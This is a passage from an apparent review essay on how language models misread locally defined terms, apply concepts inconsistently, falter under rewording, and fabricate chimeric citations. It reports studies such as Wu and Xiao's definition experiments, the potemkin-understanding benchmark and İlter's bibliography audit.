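The rule permits a clarifying question, because a question makes no claim about Ronaldo, but it permits silence for the same reason and gives no grounds for preferring the question. It may also count against the answer most people would probably like best, which gives both players' totals and labels them. Both totals are true, but Floridi and colleagues count even true statements as hallucinations if they are off-topic, as with the Klarna chatbot's advice on Python, and the Brazilian's total may be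 off-topic for someone who asked about Cristiano. Ellinger and Groh's scoring, which accepts an answer that covers every interpretation that fits, seems more sensible here.

Another drawback is that the rule ignores how likely each reading is. Even if 99 users in 100 mean Cristiano Ronaldo, the model can't give a total, because the hundredth means someone else. Such a strict rule might suit questions about medical dosages better than questions about football.

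To apply the rule, a model must also recognize that the word has several readings. In the distribution agreement, the safe answer about a similar name that is not on the list would be that it depends on how the contract defines "Trademarks". A model that recognizes only the everyday meaning has no other reading to compare it with, so the wrong answer will seem to satisfy the rule.

### When the text hides the ambiguity

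Huang and colleagues tested a case of this kind by removing a rule, such as a ban on accessing certain information, from some of the tasks. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but they broke the missing rule in every completed run. Nobody could expect the agents to obey a rule they had never seen, but they rarely asked about such limits, presumably because nothing in the task looked incomplete.

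Wu and Xiao studied the same problem for words. They wrote multiple-choice questions whose correct answers depend on a local definition, each with four options, in four sets:

- **Invented vocabularies.** They made up terms for a trading desk and a restaurant group, which let them control whether each term was an everyday word with a new meaning, an invented word or a word in its usual sense. This set has 761 usable questions.
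- **Commercial contracts.** A public collection of 510 contracts, called CUAD, supplied 6,529 questions. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 of them.
- **Reddit communities.** The glossaries of 35 communities, where a word like "tank" has a local meaning, supplied 1,391 questions.
- **A cryptocurrency exchange.** Its technical documentation, which gives words like "pool" and "position" a precise scope, supplied 379 questions.

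GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash took the tests, though not every model took every test. DeepSeek Flash was V4 for the invented vocabularies and V4.1 for later runs. The models answered each question once without the definition and once with it.

Wu and Xiao first checked whether the models could follow a definition, using 1,244 items from an older test in which people had written new meanings for words. GPT-5.6 Terra applied the new meaning 95.0% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 99.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. So if either GPT model gets a question wrong without a definition, an inability to use definitions is unlikely to be the reason.

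On 456 questions from the invented vocabularies, two of the models made the following errors without definitions:

| Type of word | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Word in its usual sense | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Both models did much better on invented words than on redefined everyday ones. This is some evidence against the idea that missing reference causes the errors, because the models had never seen the invented words and so had nothing to link them to. An everyday word's familiar meaning seems to cause more errors than having no meaning at all. The comparison is imperfect because each type of word had its own questions. The context must also have revealed a good deal about the invented words, because the models did better than random guessing among four options, which would be wrong 75%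 of the time.

One of the real contracts, for example, defines "Term" as the period from the signing date to the end date. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked how long the required insurance must stay in force, and it answered correctly only when it had the definition. Wu and Xiao estimate that without definitions the model would get 13.2% of all 6,529 contract questions wrong.

### Errors that repeat

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which made it obvious that the model was guessing. But asking again cannot expose a stable error, which is a wrong answer that a model repeats every time.

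To measure how common stable errors are, Wu and Xiao examined ten more answers, produced with more randomness, to each of the 229 questions from the invented vocabularies that DeepSeek V4 Flash had initially got wrong. On 93 of the questions (41%), all ten answers repeated the same mistake. On another 61, all ten were right, so the original errors were slips. A majority vote of the ten answers left 142 of the 229 errors uncorrected. It helped least with redefined everyday words, where 65% of the errors remained, compared with 43% for words in their usual sense.

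Checking answers with a second model is not much of a safeguard either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra failed, compared with about 29% if their errors were unrelated. Two models that have learned the same everyday English are likely to misread the same word in the same way.

Wu and Xiao also tested whether a model's uncertainty gives any warning. They scored each answer by how much the ten further answers disagreed and by how little confidence the model stated, and measured both with a statistic called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect warning signal has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the results were:

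| Type of word | Disagreement between answers | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday word with a new meaning | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Word in its usual sense | 0.60 | 0.64 |

For redefined everyday words, neither signal is clearly better than chance. The figure of 0.46 would mean the model was slightly more confident when wrong, but the sample is small enough that this could be an accident.

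Stated confidence works noticeably better for invented words. This fits the experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names, because an invented word looks unfamiliar, while "Trademarks" looks like a word the model has seen many thousands of times. The parallel is only suggestive, since nobody has checked whether the same internal features are involved.

Confidence becomes more useful once the model has the definition. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence. On the contract questions, the AUROC of its confidence score was 0.64 without definitions and 0.87 with short explanations based on them. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that confidence is less informative when the model lacks the definition, which is when the user most needs a warning.

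### What a definition repairs

Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definition raised its accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. The definition corrected 209 errors and made 6 right answers wrong. With an explanation that another model had drafted from the source, accuracy was 95%.

Wu and Xiao also had DeepSeek write its own explanation of each term, given the field but not the source. With this explanation in its input, the model's accuracy reached only 71%. The explanation corrected 86 errors but made 79 right answers wrong. On the Reddit glossary questions, DeepSeek's own explanations lowered its accuracy from 66% to 62%. Longer reflection on what a word usually means evidently does not replace finding out what it means in the document.

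Some of the improvement could have come from the model picking the option that shared words with the definition. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where no option stood out in this way. On these questions, the source definition raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, and the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

These results support a narrow version of the claim about missing reference. The model lacked a link between a word and its meaning in a particular document, and supplying that link removed most of the errors. But the link came from more text, without experience of restaurants or trading desks, and the statistical account would predict the same improvement.

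On 1,500 questions about real contracts, giving GPT-5.6 Terra the extracted definitions raised its accuracy only from 79% to 84%. With the definitions, it corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The gain may have been small partly because a contract's definitions often refer to other material. In one case, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. A model attributed 53 of the 157 uncorrected errors to following a word's everyday meaning instead of its definition, and 39 to defects in the questions, but Wu and Xiao do not treat these labels as reliable.

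The result also depends on the question. For a separate set of 671 contract questions, each built around a definition, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. A definition helps most when it is enough to answer the question, but a lawyer's questions probably depend on several clauses.

A model can use a document's definition of a term only if that definition is in the text it receives. Products that answer questions about long documents often use retrieval, which gives the model only a few relevant passages. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with the contracts, which retrieved eight passages at a time, those passages included the relevant definition in only 29% to 44% of cases. Retrieval can find a clause about reporting unauthorised use because it resembles a question on that subject, but the sentence that defines "Trademarks" may not resemble the question or the clause. One remedy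 is to look up every defined term that appears and add its definition to the passages. With the most elaborate of three search methods, this raised accuracy from 82% to 88%.

### Questions and answers written by a model

The main weakness of these experiments is the answer keys. A model drafted most of the questions and the answers that Wu and Xiao counted as correct. Two other models checked the keys by each answering 20 questions from every set with access to the source. Both agreed with the key on 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies and 13 of the contract questions, but on only 5 for the cryptocurrency exchange and 3 for Reddit. For most of the Reddit questions, neither model found a single answer that the source clearly supported. Wu and Xiao therefore treat the cryptocurrency and Reddit sets as exploratory, and the error rates of 15% to 30% on those sets are weak evidence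 of how often models misread community slang.

One of the two researchers also reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed. The researcher found support for 10 of the answer keys, judged 14 questions invalid or poorly supported, and left 3 as borderline. Wu and Xiao report that removing the 14 questions hardly changes their results. That is not very reassuring, because removing 14 questions from a few thousand could hardly have changed much, and nobody has reviewed most of the others. The comparison between types of word is more reliable than the other results because it comes from the set whose answer keys held up best.

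Wu and Xiao also found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, can predict which questions larger models will get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.85 for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the invented vocabularies. This could help a company choose difficult questions for testing its products. But the method checks how little probability the small model gives to the correct answer, so it requires an answer key and cannot be used to warn users whose questions have none. It also predicts errors on words in their usual sense, so it measures general difficulty more than the difficulty caused by hidden meanings.

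The models had to choose one of four options, so they could not give the best response to a missing definition, which is to ask for it or say that the answer depends on it. The error rates therefore show which meaning a model defaults to. Models might do better if they could ask, but the evidence on clarifying questions gives little reason to expect that they would ask often.

It is also unclear how often hidden definitions cause trouble in ordinary work. Wu and Xiao added definitions to two established tests of contract reading, one on finding clauses and one on whether a contract supports a given statement. Scores changed by at most 0.3 points on the first and 1.1 on the second. Wu and Xiao had designed their own questions to fall on the boundaries of definitions, but the established tests may contain few such questions.

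## How consistently does a model use a word across tasks and wordings?

In Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies, a definition from the source fixed most errors. But a model that can state a correct definition may still misuse the word. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. A model may also change its answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Both kinds of inconsistency can make it seem that the model's words have no fixed reference.

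### Explaining a rhyme scheme and getting it wrong

Mancoridis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line read "Lies a lonely cat, sitting", followed by a blank. GPT-4o filled in "soft". But when they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

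GPT-4o could identify these two words as non-rhyming, so it already had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. It may have matched the wrong lines, because "soft" sounds close to "frost" and "lost", which end the other two lines.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to expose the misunderstanding. They call such a set of questions a keystone set, and define it using three ingredients:

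- X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples.
- An interpretation f gives each string in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones.

A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but differs from it on some other string. Agreement on S guarantees a correct interpretation only for f in F_h, so a model could pass an exam designed for people while misunderstanding the concept in a way that no person does.

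### Thirty-two concepts

As their keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined these concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classification:** decide whether an example is an instance of the concept.
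- **Generation:** write an instance that also meets some extra constraints.
- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The classification figure is easy to misread. Guessing would be right half the time on that task, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to give a guesser a score of 1. The actual error rate is 0.55/2 = 27.5%, which means the models classified 72.5% of the examples correctly. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, so accuracy on those tasks was 60%. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for classification, but its results for the seven models average 0.55.)

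The results also depend on the combination of subject and task. On average, the seven models got about 21% of game theory classifications wrong, compared with 35% for psychological biases. But in generation, they failed about 71% of the time for game theory and 16% for biases. If the models simply had a poor grasp of game theory, they should have done badly at both tasks.

Some failures may have little to do with the concept. A game theory task might require every number in a payoff table to be different, and a model could understand the concept but still break that rule. Writing a haiku involves counting syllables, which may be hard for a model that receives words as tokens, as counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" was. In the bias classification task, the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists about posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting". A model might know what catastrophizing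 is but disagree with them about a particular post.

### Marking its own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models' ideas of the concepts were mistaken but consistent, or contradictory. They had each model write five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each example was an instance. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average, ranging from about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The paper doubles these rates to get incoherence scores, which were 0.22 on average, 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o.

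The table below gives ordinary percentages for the seven models that took both tests, with the doubled figures halved:

| Model | Wrong classifications | Failed generations | Failed edits | Self-contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
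| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The comparison between models only weakly supports Mancoridis and colleagues' conclusion that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself often but had the fewest failures in generation and editing. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself but failed more than half of its edits. A more consistent model apparently isn't always more competent, although seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

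Another test was automated. After answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them, and wrote versions of its answers with a subtle error. It then marked both kinds of answer. About 31% of the marks were wrong (a score of 0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a contradiction means the model misunderstood the concept when either answering or marking. That seems too strong, since an arithmetic slip or a failure to spot a small planted error would also produce a contradiction. o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself in the earlier test, gave the wrong mark about a third of the time in this one.

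### Would people do better?

People who can define a concept can't always use it, although the claim that no person would make these mistakes depends on their being able to. Plenty of students memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium for an exam but can't find one in a table of payoffs. If even one person can define a concept without being able to use it, a definition isn't a keystone in the paper's sense, and a model that fails in the same way isn't showing a distinctly non-human misunderstanding. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows how large the gap between defining and using a concept is in people.

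Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They required a model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, then checked whether it could answer ten further questions. The extra requirement improved the results only modestly. But a model with 90% accuracy would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if its errors were independent. They also give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would surely not make. These examples make it plausible that models sometimes fail in strange ways, but the researchers picked them for that purpose, so they don't show how often this happens.

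### Does the gap shrink in newer models?

The models in the potemkin study are far behind those of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on current models. Some of the original results suggest that reasoning before answering helps with consistency. Of the three reasoning models in the self-marking test, o1-mini contradicted itself 8% of the time, o3-mini 1.5% and DeepSeek-R1 2%. R1 also misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, compared with about 24% for DeepSeek-V3. But R1 did worse than V3 at editing and at classifying biases, so reasoning didn't help on every task.

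In a related comparison that includes a more recent model, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights and people's actual circumstances. A judge scored how well each model understood a situation and how well it reasoned about what the situation permitted. All the models did better at understanding, but the gap was 28% to 37% for the four weakest, 12% to 13% for three stronger models and 5% for GPT-6.1-sol. This suggests the potemkin gap has shrunk in the best models too, though drawing conclusions from a situation is a different task from applying a word one has defined.

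Large gaps remain in other tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. The differences ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. Further training or hints in the input closed part of the gap, so at least some of these failures aren't due to a fixed limit on what the models can do.

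A model may fail to apply a concept because it lacks a fact that the task also requires. *KLEAR* (2026) addressed this with sets of Korean questions that draw on the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. When the researchers put the relevant knowledge in the input, eight models still got between 6% and 37% of the hardest questions wrong. Adding statements that explained how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy by a further 3 to 15 points. Similarly, *CORE* (2025) reports that when models were asked to explain the concept behind a mathematics exercise they had just failed, they usually did so correctly.

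### Asking the same question in other words

A model that relies on what words mean should give the same answer when a question uses different words for the same thing. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the wording of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, they recorded how many percentage points a model lost on the most harmful version:

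| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Paraphrasing the questions, by replacing words or rearranging sentences, barely affected Claude's performance. GPT-5's performance fell more, but each test ran only once, so some of the difference could be random variation. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made some questions easier. People's own rewordings might therefore lower performance more.

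Typos did the most damage to both models, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They changed one letter in a tenth of the words, such as "expkains" for "explains". Averaged over four tests, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. When the model reasoned before answering, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Inserting "um" or "you know" had little effect on the smaller models they studied in detail. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with adjacent letters swapped.

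The damage seems to begin when a misspelt word is split into unusual tokens, which then receive disproportionate attention from the model. Zhu and colleagues tried to undo this inside four small models. Restoring the normal pattern of attention made three of them significantly worse, because they then attended to the right positions, which still held the wrong tokens. Restoring both the attention and the original tokens recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. These are failures to recover a word from its spelling, so they reveal little about whether the model's words refer to things. Many of the errors on GSM8K involved numbers, and a person who knows what a number means may also be unable to recover a mistyped one from the rest of the sentence.

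### New names, numbers and details

Another way to vary the wording is to change the names in a school maths problem, which should not make it any harder. Researchers have often used the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, which changes the names and numbers in such problems, to argue that models are fragile. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated the effect with stricter statistics and found that for five models it vanished under every prompt tested. The paper covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

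Changing a number can also make the arithmetic harder, but *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that its test model handled the arithmetic in GSM-Symbolic reliably when it reasoned in words. Having the model write a program instead did not make it more robust, because a program still gives the wrong answer if the model misreads the problem and sets up the wrong equation.

An irrelevant detail can interfere with solving a word problem by making the problem longer, adding a number, or seeming to matter. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects by comparing a misleading clause with a harmless one that has the same length and digits. Any difference in accuracy must then come from how the model interprets the clause. Harmless padding without digits changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points, so extra length alone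 had little effect.

Synonyms come closest to testing reference, because they are different names for the same object. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested small language models trained to carry out tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. These agents still did well when an instruction added words to an object's usual name, but their success rates collapsed when it used a different name, as if someone had asked for the couch instead of the sofa. Models without this training declined more moderately.

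The agents failed to connect two words with one thing even though they had practised acting on objects and getting feedback, so the usual explanation, that a model needs contact with something beyond text, doesn't fit. Their median performance with unfamiliar names was worse than that of models without this practice. The training had apparently made their success depend on a particular word. Practice with several names for each object might prevent this by giving the agents a reason to treat the names alike.

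Models can make errors when a text is reworded, even if its meaning depends on nothing outside it. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short computer programs, then rewrote the programs without changing what they do, and also changed the inputs. Performance generally fell a little, but GPT-5.2's fell substantially. The rules of the programming language completely determine the output, so a camera or a link to physical objects would not have given the models any information they needed.

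### Judging definitions of software terms

Wu and Xiao advise companies to keep definitions tied to their sources, and they cite *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026). Ejaz, Peña and Herbold took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some words with related ones. For instance, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets a neural network's structure and how it learns, and the faulty version doesn't mention a neural network.

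Ejaz and colleagues expected models to accept the correct definitions easily and to miss the subtle faults. They found nearly the opposite:

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Faulty definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
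| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

Most of these models averaged only somewhat better than the 50% that a model would get by rejecting every definition. Their high scores on faulty definitions come largely from a tendency to reject definitions in general. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest faulty definitions but had the best average.

Ejaz and colleagues read samples of the explanations and found that most models had usually invented a fault in the correct definitions they rejected. In 62% of the wrong rejections sampled from GPT-5.2 with reasoning, however, the criticism was accurate but stricter than the standard required. Opus often noticed that something was missing from a faulty definition and accepted it anyway. These two models may have disagreed with the researchers partly about how complete a definition must be to count as "correct",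 which the prompt did not explain.

The prompt may also have left out the term being defined. The printed prompt reads "Is this technical definition correct?" and has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the models weren't given the term, they had to guess what the text was supposed to define, and rejecting it would often have been reasonable. Ejaz and colleagues used only this wording.

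Ejaz and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction teaches models which terms occur together but gives them only a superficial grasp of how the concepts relate. This is close to the claim that models know words only through other words. Their suggestion would explain why the models detected swapped words more easily than missing phrases. It does not explain why Opus accepted 75% of the correct definitions and Sonnet only 22%, or why turning on reasoning doubled GPT-5.2's acceptance rate, since all of these models were first trained to predict the next word. Ejaz and colleagues acknowledge that a general bias towards rejection could explain their results instead.

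In one case, GPT-5.2 with reasoning judged an incomplete definition correct even though its own paraphrase restored the missing idea. The standard describes standby redundancy as spare parts that stay inactive until "a failure occurs in a primary element", and the faulty version left out "in a primary element". The model evidently had the information needed to spot the omission but did not compare it with the definition.

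### Does inconsistency show that reference is missing?

People who misuse a word can still refer to something with it, like Putnam's speaker who calls an elm a beech. Similarly, a psychology student who defines the sunk cost fallacy correctly and then overlooks an example of it has made a mistake about that fallacy. A model's misuse of a word it has defined doesn't show that its words refer to nothing, unless there is some reason to treat the model's mistakes differently.

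Mancoridis and colleagues argue that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. If they are right, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. But this concerns what an examiner can infer from an answer, so an externalist could accept it and still say that a model's words get their referents from the community that wrote its training text.

Missing reference also doesn't easily explain why the same model succeeds at one task and fails at another. GPT-4o's word "rhyme" had the same history, and the same link to rhymes or lack of one, when the model explained the ABAB scheme as when it wrote "soft". Rhee's idea that a conversation activates only part of a referential profile explains this better, because a model could have the right information and fail to activate it. KLEAR's results suggest that activation isn't always enough, since models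 still made errors when given the relevant knowledge. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) similarly found that supplying definitions greatly improved models' explanations of their decisions but often didn't make the decisions more accurate.

The best evidence here for a gap in experience comes from *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned feelings and other internal states less often than people did, and verbal associations more often. Larger models were no closer to people. When the models rated concepts instead, they showed a reasonable understanding of these categories, and two Gemma models had internal features that tracked them. So the models had learned something about the experiential side of abstract words but rarely mentioned it when describing them freely. This differs from how people talk about concepts,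 but omitting feelings from a description is not a factual error.

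## How does a model come to fabricate a citation?

It is much easier to agree on whether a citation is correct than on whether a model has applied a word like "catastrophizing" correctly, because a citation is supposed to refer to one existing work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose citations for this reason to measure hallucination on a large scale in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Finding other false statements usually requires someone to read long texts and judge each claim, while a citation can be checked by finding out whether the cited work exists. If a missing link between words and things causes errors, those errors should appear in citations.

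### Filling the slots

A citation has slots for the authors, title, venue (such as a journal or conference), year and often an identifier, such as a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publication online. A library catalogue keeps the contents of all these slots together in one record. A language model may have memorised a famous citation whole, but it still fills the slots one after another, with probabilities that multiply like this:

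p(authors) × p(title | authors) × p(venue | authors, title) × …

Each factor depends on how well the next piece fits the pieces before it, not on whether a work with all those features exists. Small error rates also compound. If a model fills each of five slots correctly 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones are right, it gets the whole citation right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes fabricated citations as combinations of tokens that often occur together. In a machine learning citation, for example, the surname Vaswani and the conference NeurIPS are both likely, whether or not Vaswani presented the cited paper there.

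The venue is probably the easiest part of a citation to make up plausibly, because a field has a limited number of journals and their names recur constantly. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short papers. Only 2% of the made-up articles were attributed to made-up journals. Books are less predictable, and when GPT-3.5 made up a book chapter, it also made up the book in 57% of cases.

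Author names are often real too. Zhao and colleagues estimate that names in hallucinated citations are 22% less likely than names in real citations to match any known author. The names that do match tend to belong to prominent researchers, who had published 69% more than the authors in comparable real citations.

An invented title can consist of a field's stock phrases. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) shows five papers that a chatbot invented, and four of their titles start with "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic". A model can give a plausible year more easily than the correct one. Walters and Wilder found the wrong year in 16% of GPT-4's citations to real works. For older works, the models often gave the date the work was posted online.

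The identifier, such as a DOI, is the part of a citation that specifies a work most precisely, but it also has the least pattern for a model to learn. The first part of a DOI indicates who registered it, while the rest can be arbitrary. When GPT-4 cited real papers in a study by Chelli and colleagues, it got 84 of 85 titles right but only 17 of 84 DOIs.

A working DOI doesn't show that the cited paper exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 works it had made up. Twenty-one of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

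For an externalist, then, the surname and the venue in a fabricated citation may refer perfectly well. What has no referent is the combination.

### The real REPE and the fabricated one

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found such combinations in published bibliographies. He audited 50 survey papers about language models posted between September 2025 and January 2026 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, often before peer review. He took 9,281 bibliography entries from the authors' typesetting files and set aside web pages, software and entries he could not check, which left 9,012. His program matched 8,645 of these to existing works, and another 41 were real works with a faulty identifier. That left 326 to review by hand.

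Thirteen of the 9,012 entries were fabricated, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). İlter could not trace four of them to any publication. The other nine were chimeric citations, which combine parts of real works into one that does not exist. Two papers contained eleven of the thirteen, and 46 papers contained none. İlter prepared his verdicts with help from Claude, and no second person checked them independently. He left four other entries unresolved, but counting them all as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

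One chimeric citation concerns REPE, a real method for helping software understand speech in several languages:

| Slot | Fabricated citation | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle about aligning representations and predictions |
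| Venue | EMNLP, main proceedings | ACL, short papers |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |
| Identifier | A DOI in the right form for EMNLP | A different DOI |

Each incorrect detail in the fabricated citation is close to the correct one. EMNLP and ACL are both leading conferences on language technology. Intent detection and slot filling are the standard tasks in the real paper's field, so the fabricated title describes the work rather well. A reader who knew of REPE might find this citation more convincing than the real one, whose main title doesn't mention it.

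Another chimeric citation lists Cigdem Turan as Ceyda Turan and Nico Andersen as Nora Andersen, and gives their paper's journal as *Patterns* instead of *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Two of the nine citations give the correct arXiv identifier of the real paper but distort other details. One cites Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to its title. The other cites a paper called CodeMixBench with two extra authors, an altered title and the wrong conference. A program that checks only whether the identifier leads to a real paper would accept both. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine, partly because a search for an altered title often failed to find the real paper.

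These two cases make a citation a slightly less clear test of reference than it first seems, because someone has to decide how much of it can be wrong before it no longer refers to a given work. One entry has the identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, but its listed authors and title don't match any existing paper. İlter counts this as a fabrication. Another entry has the correct identifier of a paper on power grids but the wrong title and initials, and he counts it as a real work with altered details.

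A reader also can't tell from the entries how they came about. A language model could have produced them, but so could software that imported faulty data or an author working from memory. One real *Nature* article is listed under "Jo, A.", apparently a garbled version of its illustrator's name. Human error is a less likely explanation for the entries in the two worst papers. One credits real systems to generic pairs of names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa", and the other lists the same two invented co-authors on two different entries.

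### How 0.14% first came out as 17%

The first version of İlter's paper, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in these surveys did not lead to a source. After a reader's question, he re-examined the figure and found that his own software had produced it.

That software had extracted text from PDF files, a process that often loses spaces. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program treated the DOI and the words that followed as one long identifier, which did not resolve. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for citations. Of the 939 citations it flagged, 652 were real works that the later audit verified automatically, and 208 matched no entry in the authors' bibliographies. None of the 939 was among the thirteen fabrications, nine of which were in papers from which the program had extracted no citations.

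Rare errors are hard to count because even a good detector produces more false alarms than correct flags. A program that wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine citations would raise about 90 false alarms among İlter's 9,012 entries. Even if it caught all thirteen fabrications, only about one flag in eight would be correct. İlter's improved program had the same problem, as its first list of 49 suspects included only five of the thirteen. He found the other eight by reading the entries, because their titles were so similar to real ones that the program had classed them as partial matches.

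A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist, because the database may be incomplete, the query may have failed, or the program may have garbled the title.

### What happens when researchers ask for citations

İlter's 0.14% describes what authors left in their surveys, possibly after deleting many bad suggestions. Fabrication rates are much higher in experiments where researchers ask models for citations, ranging from 19.9% to 91.4% in experiments from 2023 to 2025, according to Zhao and colleagues.

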